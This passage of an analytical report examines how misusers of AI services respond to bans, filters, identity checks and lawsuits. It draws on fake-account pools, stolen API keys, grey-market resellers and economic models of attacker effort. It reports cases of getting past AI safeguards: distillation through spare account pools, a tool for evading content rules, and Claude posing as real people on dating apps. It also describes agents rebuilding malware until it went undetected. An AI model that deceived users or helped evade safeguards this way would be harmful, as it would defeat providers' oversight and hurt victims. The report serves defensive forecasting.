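- n is the number of requests sent from all these accounts before the ban.

Suppose a propagandist pays $10 for an account (an invented price), sends 2,000 requests before it is banned, and can replace it immediately. The ban costs half a cent per request. If the provider also finds and bans nine unused spare accounts bought at the same price, the cost rises to 5 cents per request. An attacker who expects to lose accounts regularly can budget for replacements.

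The interruption matters most to someone who needs a good model for a long project. The ban on the consultant in Mali stopped the design of the surveillance system, but a scammer translating messages could probably switch to another chatbot the same day.

Clues from one ban can also help a provider catch the next account sooner. When Anthropic investigated the account behind the orthopoxvirus grant application, it traced the operator's logins to equipment shared with a group of fake accounts that it had already banned. The account belonged to a reseller, a service that sells access to a model without the provider's permission. The reseller had more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Closing the account would cut off all of them, but each could look for another reseller.

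### Alibaba's second pool

Operators linked to Alibaba reached Claude through two main pools of fake accounts. When Anthropic banned the first pool, which contained nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to the second. Their 151 million exchanges with Claude peaked at almost 3 million a day, from more than 3,500 accounts.

Nobody has published what these accounts cost. At $10 each, replacing the first pool would have cost $50,000:

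$50,000 ÷ 151 million exchanges = $0.00033 per exchange

That is 33 cents per thousand exchanges, less than the cheapest services charge to solve a thousand CAPTCHAs. Even at $100 per account, the ban would have added $3.30 per thousand exchanges. Either cost would be negligible for a company training its own AI models.

The interruption was short because Alibaba evidently had the second pool ready, much as the pharmacy programme 33Drugs kept accounts at four banks. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from two other Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so Alibaba was probably sharing a reseller's network and did not have to build the whole pool itself.

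The ban's effect is harder to judge because Anthropic does not give the date of the ban or compare traffic before and after it. A ban that halved daily traffic would have protected a good deal even though the campaign continued, but if traffic stayed level, Alibaba lost little more than the price of the accounts.

Other Chinese companies used their accounts very differently, as Anthropic's figures show. The last column is a calculated average.

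| Campaign | Fake accounts | Exchanges | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million in a day | 860 |
| Zhipu, ten days | 273 | 770,609 | 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 6 |

Moonshot was secretly passing its own customers' requests to Claude. If it had paid $10 for each account and lost them all after ten days, the bans would have cost it about 18 cents per request. Alibaba's accounts would have cost about a tenth of a cent per request if they had lasted ten days at the peak rate. Monitoring can therefore be expensive for attackers if it forces them to send few requests through each account. Moonshot may not have been trying to hide, though. Its accounts belonged to a reseller network and could also have been carrying requests from the network's other customers.

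Anthropic tries to link suspicious accounts to one organisation and act against all of them, instead of banning each as it appears. This increases k, the number of accounts the attacker loses at once. But the investigation takes time, and a lab can keep collecting answers in the meantime.

### Spending someone else's money

Some attackers use a real customer's access instead of a fake account. A business usually connects its software to a model with an API key, a string of characters that identifies the customer and lets the provider bill them for usage. According to Anthropic, a thief can resell a stolen key, use it for free computing, and hide their identity, because the provider's records attribute the activity to the key's owner.

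Bans are much less effective against people who misuse a service through someone else's account. Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025), from a lawsuit over stolen keys, says the company emails the customer when it confirms abuse on its Azure cloud service. Unless the abuse is severe or repeated, Microsoft usually lets the customer explain or fix the problem before it suspends their access. If the abuser is using a stolen key, the victim of the theft receives the warning and any suspension, while the thief loses a key that may have cost nothing.

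In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking, politically motivated hacker used Claude against European political parties, media and think tanks. The month-long campaign used only stolen keys. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the hacker had reached the internal systems of at least 14. The hacker also built a website where anyone could search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement.

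The hacktivist had written software to collect keys and switch between them, so losing one would have caused little delay. The hacktivist acted alone and apparently for political reasons, so an analyst who looked only for attackers with a large income would have missed this adaptation. Claude helped with much of the programming in the campaign, and that kind of help lowers C for people who previously lacked the means to build such tools.

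ShinyHunters is a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. Its affiliates took AI keys from several organisations they had broken into, and used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack others, including a French retail chain. They had broken in for the data anyway, so taking the key required almost no extra effort. It would have been worth using even if it had stopped working sooner.

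Heavy use should make a stolen key easier to notice. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes victims with fraudulent bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026), which summarises Google's findings, says some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a day, and some reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access. Few companies would overlook a bill like that for long, but a thief who spends $50 a day on a large company's key might go unnoticed for weeks. A spending limit on each key would reduce both the victim's loss and the key's value to the thief.

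Criminals also use stolen keys in products they sell to others. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found stolen keys powering an automated hacking tool sold on criminal forums. A criminal who rents a tool like this may have no account with the AI provider that the provider could ban.

### The price of resold access

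Buyers who pay a reseller for access don't have to deal with lost accounts themselves, because the reseller finds the accounts and keys and replaces them when they stop working. Toolmakers have a similar arrangement with their customers.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* reports that resellers in China charge as little as 10 percent of the official price for Claude. They operate openly on sites such as GitHub, Taobao and Telegram. David reports that a service called Jet Night offers unlimited use for about $60 a month, and that Google believes it runs on stolen keys. Someone banned from a provider could join Jet Night for one month's fee, and would lose at most that fee if the service closed.

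An honest business could not survive by charging a tenth of the official price. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whose investigation was the basis for the Tom's Hardware article, found that resellers keep prices down by using stolen credentials, secretly supplying a different model, and selling customers' questions and the model's answers as training data. Anthropic found that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude, and that MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company, apparently to collect such records. Income from data lets a reseller charge customers less than it costs to provide their access.

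New resellers can enter the market easily. Willison (2026) notes that many resellers run open-source software made for legitimate businesses. In ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian describes public lists that rank the main resellers by current price and reliability, and many small sellers that come and go. Resellers are therefore a poor chokepoint for now. A customer whose supplier disappears can pick the next one on the list, whereas a pharmacy that lost its bank might have needed weeks to find another.

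Most of the demand for resold access probably has nothing to do with crime. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) attributes the market's growth to AI companies' restrictions on where they sell, since many researchers who need leading models live in places such as China. These customers give resellers a steady income, and a few criminals can use the same service without paying to develop it. A provider that started selling in more countries would take honest customers away from resellers, but it would have to accept the legal and security risks that led it to restrict sales.

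Buyers also get cheated. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered discounted access to Claude, then sent its customers' requests to a different model. Anthropic observed that the service was not cheap either. Unlike the sellers of WormGPT, the group profited from its customers a second time, by using its software to steal their Anthropic login details and selling them to other resellers.

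Fraud of this kind lowers the value of resold access, but it does not stop people from relying on it. A Chinese studio used resellers to run a network of over 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as real people. In two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented characters talked to at least 25,000 users and sent about 2.36 million messages. An operation that large needs reliable access, and the studio evidently had it until Anthropic banned its accounts. Anthropic says its routine checks for account abuse often disrupt accounts from such networks, so the studio had probably been losing and replacing accounts all along.

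Prices could show whether bans are working, as they did with phone-verified accounts. If bans made working accounts scarce, the discount on resold access should shrink. A discount of 90 percent suggests these accounts are still plentiful, though part of the discount reflects the chance of getting a weaker model. An analyst would have to check which model each seller actually supplied before comparing prices over time.

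### Open models or resellers

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on November 24, 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency linked lower costs for attackers to widely available hacking frameworks, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These frameworks are programs that let an AI model carry out the steps of an attack. The NCSC said the frameworks exploit familiar weaknesses and give typical attackers no new capability, but work faster and more persistently than people.

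The agency did not estimate how many attackers used open models and how many used resellers. The split matters to an AI provider because requests sent through a reseller still reach the provider. Anthropic, for example, can refuse or block a reseller's requests to Claude and learn from them, even if it doesn't know who the customer is. It can't do any of this if better monitoring pushes the attacker to an open model.

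Open models have become a better substitute for monitored ones. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that their hacking abilities were approaching those of the leading American companies' models. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* warns that the most sophisticated attackers may already avoid Claude to escape monitoring, in which case Anthropic's cases understate what these attackers do. But some capable groups still accept the risk of being monitored, such as the suspected Russian state hackers whom Anthropic caught using Claude for espionage.

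### Naming the sellers

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using customers' stolen keys to make prohibited images on Azure. In December, it sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia court over a network that resold access. It later named the network Storm-2139.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into creators who wrote the software, providers who adapted it and supplied it to customers, and users. Providers often offered several levels of service at different prices. According to the complaint, customers got access to OpenAI's image generator through stolen keys, along with a program that tried to get around Microsoft's content rules. Using the program took little technical skill and no coding. The defendants made thousands of harmful images, many of them sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

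The court let Microsoft seize a website important to the operation, and the filings became public in January 2025. In February Microsoft named four people as developers: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. These were allegations in a civil case, and no court had yet tested them. Microsoft had also identified one member in Illinois and another in Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against the member in Illinois.

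The complaint describes seven users without giving their real names. Four had made prohibited images of celebrities. The other three, who seemed to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, had used the stolen access but did not appear to have broken the content rules. They may only have wanted to use the image generator without paying. Seven users are too few to represent the whole customer base, but these three fit the wider pattern of resellers serving people with no particular interest in defeating a safeguard.

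The lawsuit alarmed the group, and members speculated in their chat channels about who the unnamed defendants were. One posted what they believed was another member's real name. Others published the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. The lawyers then received emails from suspected members who blamed one another. One email claimed that a single service had over 3,500 users and that the people behind it might be stealing millions of dollars from Azure. The sender wanted Microsoft to pursue somebody else, so they may have exaggerated both figures.

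Microsoft calls this reaction evidence of a powerful deterrent. It does show that members valued their anonymity, which an ordinary ban would not have threatened, and feared what might happen if they lost it. In the investment rule, the lawsuit raised both p and L. But people can panic and then carry on, as Storm-1152 did, and Microsoft has not published a count of Storm-2139's activity after the seizure.

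Storm-2139 could also switch to other AI providers. The complaint alleges that two of the named defendants had versions of the software that worked with several other companies' AI services, and that another had one for Google's cloud. Seizing a website did not remove those versions. The members most likely to quit were probably those in countries where police would act on a referral from Microsoft. Customers had even less to fear unless Microsoft identified them too.

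Lawsuits are also slow. Microsoft first filed five months after the discovery of the stolen keys, and took two more months to name anyone. A lawsuit may be worthwhile against a large network, but a provider cannot sue every small reseller that appears on a public list.

### Checking who the customer is

Identity checks are meant to make replacement accounts expensive. When Anthropic sees signs of resale, or of use from a country where it doesn't offer Claude, it can require the user to prove their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. Checking identity documents may raise the price of an account more than checking a phone number does.

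Anthropic has not published how many users fail its checks or how many return under another identity. Criminals have experience with such checks elsewhere. One Russian-speaking group that Anthropic investigated had automated the creation of verified accounts on exchange and marketplace websites. A reseller can also spread the price of one verified account over dozens of customers. A check at sign-up doesn't stop someone from using a stolen key, because the key's owner has already passed it.

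A trusted-access programme goes further by offering a model only to approved users. ICAEW's *The AI cyber wars are hotting up* mentions one example, OpenAI's specialist model GPT-5.5 Cyber, which the company has given to organisations including British banks. An attacker has to deceive the provider, steal access from an approved user or persuade one to help, because buying an ordinary account is not enough.

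The same Russian-speaking group tried to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It had previously broken into hotel booking and financial companies, and in one case sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for stolen data. It then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen routes to the unreleased model, all of which failed. The restriction kept out a group with money and skill, but it also attracted an attack that spread to other companies. The group stole keys for several providers' models from one AI vendor and used them in further attacks, so it gained from the campaign even though it never reached the unreleased model.

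Anthropic also reports no attempts to distil its restricted models, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, while seven Chinese labs targeted the models on general sale. The labs may have judged the restricted models too hard to reach, or found the models on sale good enough. Either way, restricting access seems to have protected these models better than bans protected the others. The evidence covers only a few months, and Anthropic can count only the attempts it detects. A restricted-access programme becomes harder to defend as it grows, because attackers can pick the approved organisation with the weakest security.

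Providers can make a ban more effective by telling one another about it. After investigating the dating apps, Anthropic shared its findings with the other AI companies whose models the studio was using for pictures and suggested replies. It did the same with the companies affected by the biology platform. If those companies also closed the operators' accounts, moving to another provider would become less attractive, and g0 would fall. Anthropic does not report how the companies responded.

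Resellers give providers another reason to cooperate. Several Chinese labs used the same networks, and many networks sell access to more than one American company's models, so one provider's list of fake accounts could help another find those on its own service. Outsiders can help too, as when a tip from the investigative group All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to the propagandist in the Central African Republic. None of this prevents misuse of a model that the attacker has already downloaded.

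## Which conditions separated adaptation from exit

Few of the attackers in these cases quit when a defence stopped them, and many never tried to defeat it. The table compares 14 responses. Several entries are judgements, because nobody has published a price or a date for them.

| Case | Payoff | Next-best option | Cost of evasion | Useful life | Penalty | Sold to many buyers? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
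| CAPTCHA-reading software, 2010 | Small saving per puzzle | Good: cheap human solvers | $10,000 | About 40 days | Slight | Yes | Paid people instead |
| Phone-verified Google accounts | $85–$500 per thousand | Poor: Yahoo accounts sold for $8 | Low | Months | Slight | Yes | Adapted |
| Storm-1152's fake Microsoft accounts | Millions of dollars | Probably poor | Skilled engineers | Months | Lawsuits, public naming | Yes | Adapted |
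| Pharmacy spammers facing filters | About $4 per million messages | Good: badly protected inboxes | Low | Often under a year | Slight | Some tools | Mostly absorbed the cost |
| Pharmacies losing card payments | Profit of 10–20% of revenue | Poor: few customers paid other ways | Could exceed $1 million | Until the next complaint | Fines | Some middlemen | Most changed banks |
| Pirated-software sellers losing card payments | Smaller than the pharmacies' | Poor | A new account each time | Weeks | Fines | Some middlemen | Many closed |
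| ZeroAccess click fraud | $100,000 a day lost by advertisers | Unknown | Low to restart | Under a day | Police investigation | No | Stopped, then restarted on a smaller scale |
| Methbot ad fraud | $8,500 a day lost by advertisers | Unknown | About $80,000 a month | 27 months | Prison, years later | No | Adapted until exposed |
| Campaign against Takaichi, after a refusal | Political | Good: its own staff | Near zero | One answer was enough | None likely | No | Went ahead without ChatGPT's plan |
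| Biology platform, blocked questions | A small part of its work | Good: a competitor's model | High | Unknown | Loss of accounts | Yes | Moved those questions |
| Biology platform, banned accounts | All its access to Claude | Worse | Low | Unknown | Loss of accounts | Yes | Adapted |
| Zhipu and Fable's safeguards | Better hacking skills | Good: another leading model | High | Uncertain | Slight | No | Moved |
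| Alibaba's banned accounts | Training data | Probably worse | Low: spare accounts ready | Unknown | Slight | Shared network | Adapted |
| Hacktivist with stolen keys | Political | Unknown | Near zero | Short for each key | Possible prosecution | No | Adapted until stopped |

### Payoffs and alternatives

Attackers with a good next-best option usually took it, and none of those in the table paid much to defeat the defence.

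Some of this evidence is circular. Nobody measured how well the Takaichi campaign's staff could plan without ChatGPT, so the main evidence that they had a good alternative is that they used it. The CAPTCHA case is stronger because researchers knew the price of human labour without having to infer it from attackers' choices.

The biology platform offers the clearest comparison because the same developers replaced their banned accounts but, as far as Anthropic reports, never tried to defeat the filter. Differences in skill, motive or customers cannot explain this. The remaining explanations are how much effort or money each evasion required and how much the developers stood to gain from it.

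Attackers with poor alternatives did not always adapt. Pharmacies and sellers of pirated software both had poor substitutes for card payments, but most of the pharmacies found new banks while many of the software sellers closed. How good the alternative was largely determined whether attackers tried to evade the defence at all. Those who tried also had to recover their costs before the evasion stopped working, which the software sellers could not do.

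The Chinese influence operations that chose ChatGPT over freely available Chinese models are harder to explain this way. An analyst can easily misjudge how good an alternative looks to the attacker.

The size of the payoff was a poor predictor of whether actors adapted or quit, in ad fraud and elsewhere. Spammers, for example, carried on for years while earning a few dollars per million messages.

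### Why most possible attacks never happen

Florêncio and Herley argue in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) that someone who attacks millions of people at once needs a method that is profitable on average across all targets. The combined effort that everyone puts into protection therefore matters more than one person's mistake. Security engineers often assume that an attacker will find and use the weakest point in a system, but Florêncio and Herley argue that this is the wrong model for mass attacks.

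One of their examples is an attacker who guesses that people use their dog's name to protect a bank account. This would occasionally work, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost far more than the information is worth. Suppose, with invented figures, that each name takes $1 of work to find and that one name in 10,000 opens an account containing $2,000:

average income per name = $2,000 ÷ 10,000 = $0.20

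A million names would cost $1 million and bring in $200,000. The attacker would go bankrupt even though 100 of the victims were worth robbing.

The older cases fit this argument well. A spammer who rented a botnet at the market price would have lost money on Storm's pharmacy advertisements, although some recipients did buy. The argument also explains why criminals never use some of the methods that researchers show can get past a safeguard, since a method that works once in a demonstration may not make money over thousands of attempts.

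The argument does not apply to attackers who need to succeed only once. Someone seeking instructions for a weapon does not depend on average results, and a spy may care about only one ministry. For these attackers, the weakest point is still the right thing to examine.

### Keeping old tools

Attackers who do have a profitable method tend to keep it. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, start from evidence that web attackers were using only about 100 of the 50,000 software flaws in public databases. They explain this with a model of an attacker who has to pay a large sum up front to develop each exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw. The attacker puts off this expense for as long as the old exploit still earns enough. The wait before the next exploit is

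W = (1 ÷ δ) × ln[C ÷ r − δM ÷ (λ + δ)]

where

- C is the cost of developing the new exploit;
- r is the revenue from each computer attacked;
- M is the number of extra computers the new exploit would reach;
- λ is the rate at which owners repair the flaws;
- δ is the attacker's discount rate, meaning how strongly they prefer money now to money later.

C ÷ r is the number of computers needed to cover the cost of the new exploit. The wait is longer if the exploit is more expensive and shorter if it reaches many new computers. Taken at face value, the formula also implies that faster repair lengthens the wait, because the new exploit would lose its targets sooner too.

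The researchers tested the model on attacks that Symantec's security software had recorded on more than a million computers by 2013. When two attacks on the same computer were less than about 800 days apart, the second was more likely to reuse the old flaw than to use a new one. Even among pairs 1,000 days apart, about 20 percent used the same exploit.

The model predicts that attackers will develop only one exploit for each version of a program, but they used two against Internet Explorer 7. This apparent exception supports the model because the code for one exploit was a rearrangement of the code for the other, so the additional exploit took almost no work.

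Spammers were similarly work-averse, adopting image spam only after filters had made plain text less profitable. But 33Drugs set up spare bank accounts, and Alibaba a second pool of fake accounts, while their existing methods still worked, presumably because an interruption would have been very disruptive. The model doesn't account for that disruption.

It also explains only about a tenth of the variation in how many computers each pair of attacks reached. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that a shortage of people able to write exploits could produce the same delays. They exclude groups that pursue a few chosen targets. These groups have the money and the motive to develop tools much sooner.

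### When a better defence attracts more effort

The work-averse attacker responds to a defence that improves at a fixed rate. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) also model the defender's choices. In their Stackelberg game, the defender moves first, deciding how much to spend on finding weaknesses before attackers do and how much on repairing the damage quickly when an attacker finds one first. The attacker sees these decisions and then chooses how hard to search.

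Searching is not worthwhile for the attacker when

m × μ ≥ v × s ÷ c

where

- m is the rate at which the defender finds and fixes weaknesses first;
- μ is the rate at which the defender repairs a successful attack;
- v is the attacker's gain for each unit of time that the attack works;
- s is how quickly a unit of the attacker's effort finds a weakness;
- c is the cost of that unit of effort.

Deterrence depends on the product of the defender's two rates, so doubling the speed of repair deters as much as doubling the speed of discovery. A successful attack lasts 1 ÷ μ on average, which corresponds to the useful life in the investment rule. Majumdar and Chavan's model does not include other targets, but v can stand for the attacker's gain over its next-best option. A substitute that is 90 percent as good then cuts v by 90 percent, and the defence needed for deterrence falls by the same proportion.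 This may be why Fable's safeguards were enough to turn away a lab as capable as Zhipu.

Below the threshold, the attacker's best level of effort is

effort = [√(v × s × m ÷ (c × μ)) − m] ÷ s

The table uses the paper's illustrative values, with v at 4 and s, c and μ at 1. Only the defender's discovery rate changes.

| Defender's discovery rate | Attacker's effort | Chance that the attack succeeds |
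|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 75% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2.25 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 4 | 0 | 0% |

When the defence is weak, the attacker can succeed with little effort. When the defence is somewhat better, extra effort makes more difference to the outcome, so the attacker tries harder. Once the defence is good enough, the attacker cuts back and eventually stops. The attacker's chance of success never rises as the defence improves. A provider that counted attempted attacks after improving its filter might therefore conclude that the improvement had failed, even though fewer attacks had succeeded.

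Storm-1152 tried to hire AI engineers as Microsoft's checks improved, which looks like the rising part of this curve. ZeroAccess's operators gave up, at least for a while, after the police removed their new servers within a day. Neither case is a real test of the model, because nobody measured the rates in the formula, and a curve with this shape can fit either more or less effort after the fact.

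The defender may also do better by stopping short of deterrence. In one of the paper's examples, the cheapest policy leaves the attacker with a one-in-three chance of success, because a stronger defence would cost more than the losses it prevented. The model has no term for legal punishment. It also assumes that the attacker can see how strong the defence is, whereas attackers on AI services usually have to find out by trying.

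### Selling to many buyers

Toolmakers such as Storm-1152, the sellers of phone-verified accounts and the AI resellers were among the most persistent attackers. Most of them probably had little other use for their skills.

Sales were not enough for Xrumer's developer because the evasion failed too quickly. Methbot's operator did not need sales, because his evasion lasted long enough that he could afford to build it for his own use alone.

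### What booter seizures did

The effect of punishment is hard to judge from most of these cases because the arrests came late or never. The evidence is much better for booters, which are services like vDOS that knock websites and home internet connections offline, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Researchers can count attacks before and after the police act because they run decoy computers that booters try to use in their attacks.

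*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) modelled weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for growth and seasonal changes, and found five significant drops. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied two later rounds of website seizures.

| Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
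| Sentencing of a man linked to vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Seizure of the booter Webstresser and arrests, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai botnet and other events, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 web domains and arrests three operators, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |
| Police seize 48 booters, December 2022 | −20% to −40% | About 6 weeks at most |
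| Police seize 11 booters, May 2023 | No significant change | None |

Criminal sentences had no consistent effect. The drop after the Mirai sentencing was the deepest in the table, but other events may have disrupted the market at the same time. In April 2017, a British teenager who had run another booter, Titaniumstresser, received a two-year sentence, but no significant drop followed.

The longest effect came from closing a section of HackForums, the forum where customers found booters, compared them and came to see using them as normal. Seizing Webstresser, the largest booter at the time, removed only one seller, and the market recovered after three weeks.

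Collier and colleagues looked for drops in attacks first and then matched them to known events, so they could more easily have mistaken a coincidence for an effect. The differences between countries are some evidence that the effects were real. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks fell in the United States and much of Europe but not significantly in Russia, which does not readily hand over suspects. In the Netherlands they rose by 146 percent for four weeks, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

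Advertising was much cheaper. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google adverts telling people who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Over the previous year, attacks had been growing in both Britain and the United States, with trend-line slopes of 3.2 in Britain and 5.3 in the United States. During the campaign, the British slope fell to −0.1, while the American slope rose to 6.8. Attacks in Britain began to grow again a few months after the adverts stopped.

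Collier and colleagues doubt that this was ordinary deterrence, in which people weigh a higher risk. They think the adverts kept newcomers out by undermining a widespread belief that booting was harmless and practically legal. In the investment rule, p should therefore be the attacker's perceived chance of punishment, which a warning can change without any arrests. Booter customers may be unusually easy to influence this way. Many are young, and Vu and colleagues found that only about 2 percent of visits to seized sites came through public proxies, which hide a visitor's IP address.

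The December 2022 operation took down 48 booters, about half of those working. Of these, 25 returned, typically within 19 hours. A new web address cost very little, so returning made sense even though the replacement sites attracted 80 to 90 percent fewer visits. The other 23 did not come back under a recognisable name. One operator told customers that the income was too risky to rely on, and another began advertising for freelance programming work. A higher risk of arrest can make legal work the better option for someone with a legal trade.

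In May 2023 the police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 came back. Vu and colleagues suggest that seizures may drive out only the less committed operators, and most of the operators hit in May had already chosen to return once. An analyst who based a prediction on the first round of seizures would have expected about half to quit.

The number of attacks recovered even though the old booters did not regain their customers. New, smaller services probably took over, and the two largest booters had survived both operations. Attacks tend to decrease around Christmas, so the December seizures may have achieved less than the table suggests. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a summary by the researchers, argues that a takedown that reduces attacks for only a few weeks is still valuable if the police time it for the school holidays, when attacks are most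 common.

### When adaptation becomes cheap

Most of the older cases come from a time when only a skilled person could repair a broken tool. GTG-20006 is Anthropic's label for an espionage group whose targets and methods match those of Russian state hackers. The group managed without much of the skilled labour that such repairs once required. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

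The group's AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware. When one did, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected, then prepared it for use. People stepped in mainly to improve the agents' instructions. Each new detection by security companies used to create work for spies, because somebody had to rewrite the tool. Anthropic concludes that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders" and that, "at least in theory", capable attackers can now adapt faster than defenders can respond.

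Anthropic does not report how many times the agents rebuilt the malware, how long it took or how often the new version worked. A state agency could have paid programmers to rebuild it, so the case does not prove that rebuilding has become cheap enough for a spammer. The group needed an AI model to keep its tools working. It lost access to Claude when Anthropic intervened, but it might be able to use another model instead.

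Rules based on expensive labour still need adjusting. Rearranging the investment rule gives the shortest useful life that makes an evasion worthwhile:

break-even life = (C + pL) ÷ (g1 − g0)

Suppose an evasion brings in $5,000 a month more than the next-best option and carries a total expected punishment of $1,000. To break even, it has to last 66 days if a programmer charges $10,000 to build it, but less than a week if AI agents build it for $100. A defender who takes a month to respond would therefore deter the first attacker but not the second. The cheaper build also raises expected punishment from about 9% of the attacker's costs to about 91%.

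Cheap labour weakens each of the formal models' reassuring results. Allodi and colleagues note that as the cost of an exploit approaches zero, their work-averse attacker becomes the all-powerful attacker of older theories, who may use any flaw at any time. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, if the attacker's costs fall to a tenth, the product of the defender's discovery and repair rates must rise tenfold. The defender could achieve this by making each about 3.2 times as fast, and AI may help with both. Garg and Dev expected AI to narrow the gap between attack and defence whichever side was ahead, but they had no measurements.

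Attacks that once took too much work per victim may also become profitable. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes between attacks that cost almost the same no matter how many people they reach and attacks that take effort for each victim. Attackers who use the second kind have to find unusually valuable targets. If an AI agent could find a dog's name for 10 cents instead of $1, the scheme that lost $800,000 would make a $100,000 profit.

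The Cambridge study of underground forums found little sign that AI has transformed ordinary cybercrime so far. *The Sutton effect*, from net.wars, points out that low-level cybercrime was already heavily automated, so AI-assisted programming may save these criminals little.

AI also does not make everything an attacker needs cheaper. A pharmacy still needs a bank, and an account seller still needs phone numbers. Malware writers can often test their work against security products in private, but every attempt to evade a hosted model's filter reaches the company that runs the model. The lab that tested 12,000 requests to extract Claude's reasoning sent them to Anthropic's own servers, where Anthropic noticed them.

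### Attackers missing from the evidence

Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable and novel it has found, and says they are not typical misuse. In an invented example, a filter blocks 1,000 people, of whom 950 leave and 50 try to get around it. Ten succeed unnoticed, and the provider catches the other 40 and writes about the five most striking of those 40 cases. A reader of those five accounts would wrongly think that blocked attackers usually persist and always get caught.

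The older cases have the same bias, because people who decided against a scheme left no record. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how often attackers adapt. Zhipu's decision to give up on Fable is one of the few such decisions on record.

Even in a well-measured market, it is hard to tell whether a missing operator has quit. Researchers checked known booters every week and recorded those that disappeared, but they could not rule out that some of the 23 missing operators were running the new services that appeared afterwards. No AI provider can track its former users this way, and a person who disappears from its records may have quit, moved elsewhere, or learned to avoid detection.

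Profit-based models are least reliable for spies and ideologues. None of the state-linked or political operators described here is known to have quit because a safeguard made the work too expensive. An intelligence officer cannot drop an assignment because it stops paying, and a hacktivist may regard the effort as part of the cause. Like criminals, they still saved effort where they could. GTG-20006 automated its repairs, the hacktivist used stolen keys, and the Takaichi campaign did its own planning when ChatGPT refused. Saving effort helps explain which method each of them chose, but not what would have made them stop.

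## Forecasting evasion of AI safeguards

Someone will probably get past almost any safeguard eventually. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's testers found a universal jailbreak, which works across many forbidden requests, in every system they tested. A forecast that someone will get past a new filter is therefore nearly always right but not very useful, because a provider needs to know which actors will try and what the others will do instead.

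The comparison of past cases suggests a procedure with five steps:

1. Name the actor, the task, the safeguard and the date on which someone will check the forecast.
2. Estimate the actor's monthly gain from evading the safeguard, over and above the next-best option.
3. Price the evasion, including any workaround the actor could buy instead of building one.
4. Estimate how long the evasion will work and what punishment the actor expects.
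5. Apply the investment rule, then give probabilities for adaptation, displacement, absorbing the cost and exit that add up to 100 percent.

The rule gives only a yes or a no, so the probabilities come from the analyst's uncertainty about the inputs. An analyst who can't tell whether a workaround will last one week or two months can apply the rule to both cases and weight the results by how likely each duration is.

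Past cases can be a starting point, but the published AI cases over-represent people who persisted. The booter seizures are a better source because researchers counted every booter the police targeted. About half of the booters disappeared after the first round of seizures but none after the second, so an analyst should consider actors more likely to adapt if they have already come back once.

### Measuring the gain

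Researchers can measure part of the gain by giving the same tasks to two models. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) compares a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weak model that answers them. Its measure of the attacker's advantage is

uplift = share of tasks completed by attacking the strong model − share completed with the weak model

The uplift can be large only on hard tasks, because the weak model can already do the easy ones.

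To express this in dollars, the analyst also needs the number of tasks the attacker has and the value of each. Suppose a scammer has 100 tasks a month worth $30 each, and completes 80 percent of them with a leading model or 70 percent with an open-weight one. The gain from evasion is 100 × 0.10 × $30, or $300 a month.

Attackers can improve the weak model, so an analyst who tests an open model exactly as its developer released it may set g0 too low. Wei reports in *The “Bubble” of Risk* that about $36 of computing raised an AI agent's success on a set of hacking puzzles by over 40 percent. Hacking suits this kind of improvement because the agent gets immediate feedback on whether it has broken in, while someone writing propaganda gets no such feedback.

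### What it costs to defeat a safeguard

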